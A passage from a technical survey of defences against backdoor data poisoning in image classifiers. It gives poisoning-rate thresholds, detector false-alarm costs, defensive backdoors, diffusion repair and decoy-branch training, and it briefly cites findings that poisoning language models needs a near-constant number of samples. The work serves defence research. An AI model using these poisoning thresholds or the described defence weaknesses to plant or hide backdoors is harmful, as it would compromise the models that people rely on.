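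The blended attack worked better with 100 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 than with 590 on Tiny ImageNet, even though the 590 were a larger share of the data. The two experiments also used different networks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network.

Other work on CIFAR-10 found a similar spread. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that a sine-wave pattern was extremely effective at a 2% poisoning rate, while a random square had only middling success even at impractically high rates. In the examples Tran and colleagues illustrated, 250 poisoned images were too few to reach an ASR of about 90%, but 500 were enough. Their triggers were as small as one pixel, which may be why the attacks needed more than 75 images.

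On ImageNet, the threshold can be far higher. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three clean vision transformers on data with 1% BadNets poison, or about 12,800 images if the rate refers to the full training set. The largest network learned the backdoor, with an ASR of 97.0%, but the two smaller ones had ASRs below 0.2%. At a 10% poisoning rate, all three learned it.

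An attack with many target classes also needs more poisoned images. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a baseline attack on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had little effect until it used 8,000 poisoned images, or about eight per class, and then its ASR jumped. Even a mediocre detector could stop an attack just above such a threshold by removing enough poisoned images to bring it below.

Two studies suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested models trained without fixed classes. An attack with 300 poisoned images worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. An attack with 75 stayed effective with up to about a million images but weakened at two and three million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number also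 mattered more than the rate for language models. Enlarging the dataset therefore weakens an attack only slowly, and a defender can't assume that a low percentage of remaining poisoned images is safe.

### What false alarms cost

Losing clean images at random from a balanced dataset is surprisingly cheap. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, activation clustering wrongly flagged about 49% of the clean images. The retrained models were still 89.0% accurate on average, only about 4 points below models trained on all the data. (It caught about 49% of the poison too, so the defender would have done as well by tossing a coin.)

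The loss is more serious when it falls on one class. An FPR of 0.5% is lower than most detectors achieve, but over the whole GTSRB training set it means about 196 wrongly flagged images. If these are spread evenly across the training set, a class with 200 images loses one. If they all come from that class, four remain, and the retrained model will hardly ever recognise the sign.

A class of that size has about 60 of the 12,630 test images, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.5 points. Averaging the accuracies of the 43 classes instead would show a loss of up to 2.3 points, and a table of results by class would show which sign the model no longer recognises.

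Losing fewer clean images can also do damage if a detector mistakes GTSRB's tracks, each a series of images of one physical sign, for poison. If it removes three whole tracks from a class of 200 images, the training set shrinks by only 90 images, or 0.23%, but the class loses three of its seven or so signs.

Rare signs are hard to learn even when no training images are removed. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on clean GTSRB data, it recognised only 43.3% of the test images in the rare "go straight or left" class, while overall accuracy was probably around 99%. The target class is also at risk, as it was in Yang and colleagues' retraining tests with SCR.

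### Keeping the suspicious images

Deleting flagged images makes both kinds of detection error harmful, because a missed poisoned image keeps its full influence on the model and a clean image flagged by mistake loses all of its influence. Several methods use the flags in ways that are less drastic than deletion.

DBD, the defence that trains its features without labels, discards only the labels of suspect images and keeps the images as unlabelled training examples. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), which introduced DBD, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed fairly high even when only 30% of the images kept their labels. If too many images keep their labels, some of them will be poisoned and will recreate the backdoor.

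A defender can also treat the flagged images as a sample of the poison and use them to correct a trained model, as ABL does in its unlearning step. Goel and colleagues tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the network parameters that are unusually important for the flagged images. It removed the BadNets backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned images, far fewer than retraining needs. But it also reduced accuracy significantly, and it failed completely when the attacker swapped labels between two classes without a trigger.

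*Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a defence that corrects a network's internal representations while the network is running, using triggered inputs that a detector has caught. In most CIFAR-10 tests, the defence worked nearly as well when 10% or 20% of those inputs were actually clean.

### Planting a second backdoor

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, use the flagged images to plant a backdoor of the defender's own. Their non-adversarial backdoor works as follows:

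1. Flag a small set of suspicious images with any detector.
2. Guess the true label of each flagged image, either with a classifier trained on a small verified set or by comparing its features with the average of each class.
3. If the guess differs from the current label, add a small black patch (the "stamp") to the image and give it the guessed label. Otherwise leave the image alone.
4. Train normally on the whole dataset.
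5. Add the stamp to every image that the finished model classifies.

The model learns to predict the target class when an image carries the attacker's trigger, but not when it also carries the stamp. The stamp should have little effect on clean images.

The next table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for the input-aware attack, also called Dynamic. SPECTRE supplied the flags.

| Images flagged | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
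|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 29.0% | 53.7% | 82.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

At a 20% poisoning rate, the method stopped the attack with 2,500 images flagged, even though at least 7,500 poisoned images kept their false labels. Deleting the flagged images instead would almost certainly have left the backdoor working.

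The method is still limited by the poisoning rate. With 500 flags, the ASR rose from 1.1% to 82.2% as the rate went from 1% to 20%. The fraction of poisoned images that were stamped doesn't fully explain this. With 500 flags at a 5% rate, at most a fifth of the poisoned images were stamped, and the ASR was 29.0%. With 2,500 flags at a 20% rate, at most a quarter were stamped, but the ASR was only 0.6%. The defender's backdoor, like the attacker's, evidently needs enough examples of its own.

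Flagging too many images lowers accuracy when few are poisoned. At a 1% poisoning rate, at least 4,500 of 5,000 flagged images were false alarms, and clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 90.7%. Good label guesses limit this damage, because a clean image never gets a stamp if the guess matches its label. But they weaken the defence against clean-label attacks, where a correct guess also matches a poisoned image's label. The method then depends on some guesses being wrong.

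Even when the ASR is near zero, the model can still misclassify triggered images. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, it gave the right label to only 73% of them on average. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest classifying each image with and without the stamp and rejecting it if the predicted labels differ. The model then rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered images, while rejecting 3.4% of clean ones. The attacker's backdoor remains in the network, so anyone who runs the model without the stamp is exposed to it.

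PDB, a defensive-backdoor method from 2024, starts from a set of seed images instead of flagged ones. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with a ResNet-18 network, it cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to 1.5%, but clean accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 94.5% without a defence. Clean accuracy was 91.2% with PreActResNet-18, a very similar network, so the settings probably caused much of the loss with ResNet-18.

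### Repairing images with a diffusion model

DataElixir, the method that Zhou and colleagues developed, tries to turn each poisoned image back into a clean one with the right label. It needs a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Add noise to each training image and let the diffusion model remove it, five times over. Keep 10 intermediate pictures from each round and classify all 50.
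3. Treat the image as suspicious if the predictions change along the way, or if they agree on a label other than its own.
4. Look for a class with unusually many suspicious images, whose predictions scatter over many other classes. This is the likely target class.
5. In that class, replace suspicious images with cleaned versions, and assign labels using the predictions and a new classifier trained on the data repaired so far.

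The noise should destroy the trigger, and the diffusion model then restores ordinary details but not the trigger, which it has never seen. Wrongly flagging a clean image has no effect if the image is outside the target class. If it is in the target class, the image may lose some detail but can keep its correct label.

At a 10% poisoning rate, DataElixir had an average true positive rate of 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on Tiny ImageNet. The average attack success rate was 1.5% and 0.8% respectively, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without a defence. DataElixir also did well on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 1% to 10%.

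On Tiny ImageNet, it missed about 500 of the input-aware attack's poisoned images, yet the ASR was only 0.5%. Spectral signatures missed about 910, and the ASR was 98.0%. The difference in missed images seems too small to explain the gap in ASR. One possible reason is that the repaired images still carry traces of the trigger. With their true labels restored, they would act like cover samples and weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. Zhou and colleagues also count an image as missed if its label stays the same, even if the diffusion model has removed the trigger.

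The defence depends on the data used to train the diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues trained one on data containing the same BadNets trigger, the true positive rate fell to 85.5% and the attack success rate was 99.8%. That model still worked against four other attacks. A diffusion model trained on faces could also repair CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell to between 89.3% and 91.3%. The method is also slow because it runs five rounds of 150 denoising steps, which is 750 steps per image and nearly a billion for the full ILSVRC2012.

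### Trapping the backdoor in a side branch

The decoy-shortcut method from Zhu and colleagues doesn't flag or delete anything. It trains on all the data and tries to keep the backdoor in a part of the network that the defender later throws away:

1. Add a small side branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, parallel to the main network.
2. Train both for one epoch on the full dataset, using a weighted average of their predictions.
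3. For the remaining epochs, add loss terms that push the two branches towards different features and different predictions, and that keep the side branch on the course it has already taken.
4. Remove the side branch.

A trigger is simple enough for a shallow branch to learn quickly, while ordinary objects need the deeper network. The weight of the main network for each image is

w = E(main) / (E(main) + E(side)),

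where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, so the less certain branch gets more weight. If the side branch learns an easy clean image first, the main network still gets a chance to learn it. For a poisoned image, the extra loss terms discourage the main network from copying the side branch's answer.

On GTSRB at a 10% poisoning rate, the average ASR over seven attacks fell from 91.3% to 0.07% with a small network, while clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. Training on CIFAR-10 took about a quarter longer than usual. As with the defensive backdoor, a low ASR doesn't guarantee correct answers. In one example Zhu and colleagues examined, the main network assigned a poisoned image with high confidence to a class that was neither the target nor the correct class.

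The results depend on settings that a defender would find hard to check. On CIFAR-10, a side branch of two blocks cut WaNet's ASR to 1.3%, but the ASR stayed above 80% with one block or three. On GTSRB, some attacks still worked until Zhu and colleagues doubled the weight of one loss term. They could measure the ASR while choosing these settings, but a real defender couldn't do so without the trigger.

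Zhu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50%. The ASR stayed near zero in most cases. They report that the side branch captured the backdoor faster at higher rates. At 1%, BadNets and blended triggers were less distinctive, so the side branch also absorbed some clean images, and clean accuracy fell.

Clean accuracy also fell for WaNet above a 30% poisoning rate and for the input-aware attack above 40%. Both attacks add cover samples, another 20% of the data for WaNet and 10% for the input-aware attack, so fewer images are left untouched than if only the poisoned images were altered.

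| Poisoning rate | Untouched images, BadNets | Untouched images, input-aware | Untouched images, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

In both cases, the drop begins once fewer than half of the images are untouched, which never happens in the BadNets tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to this shortage of benign images. The shortage may not fully explain it, because the main network should still learn something from cover samples, which show ordinary objects with the right labels. Perhaps the side branch also captures some of the cover samples, since they carry similar triggers, and the main network then learns less from them.
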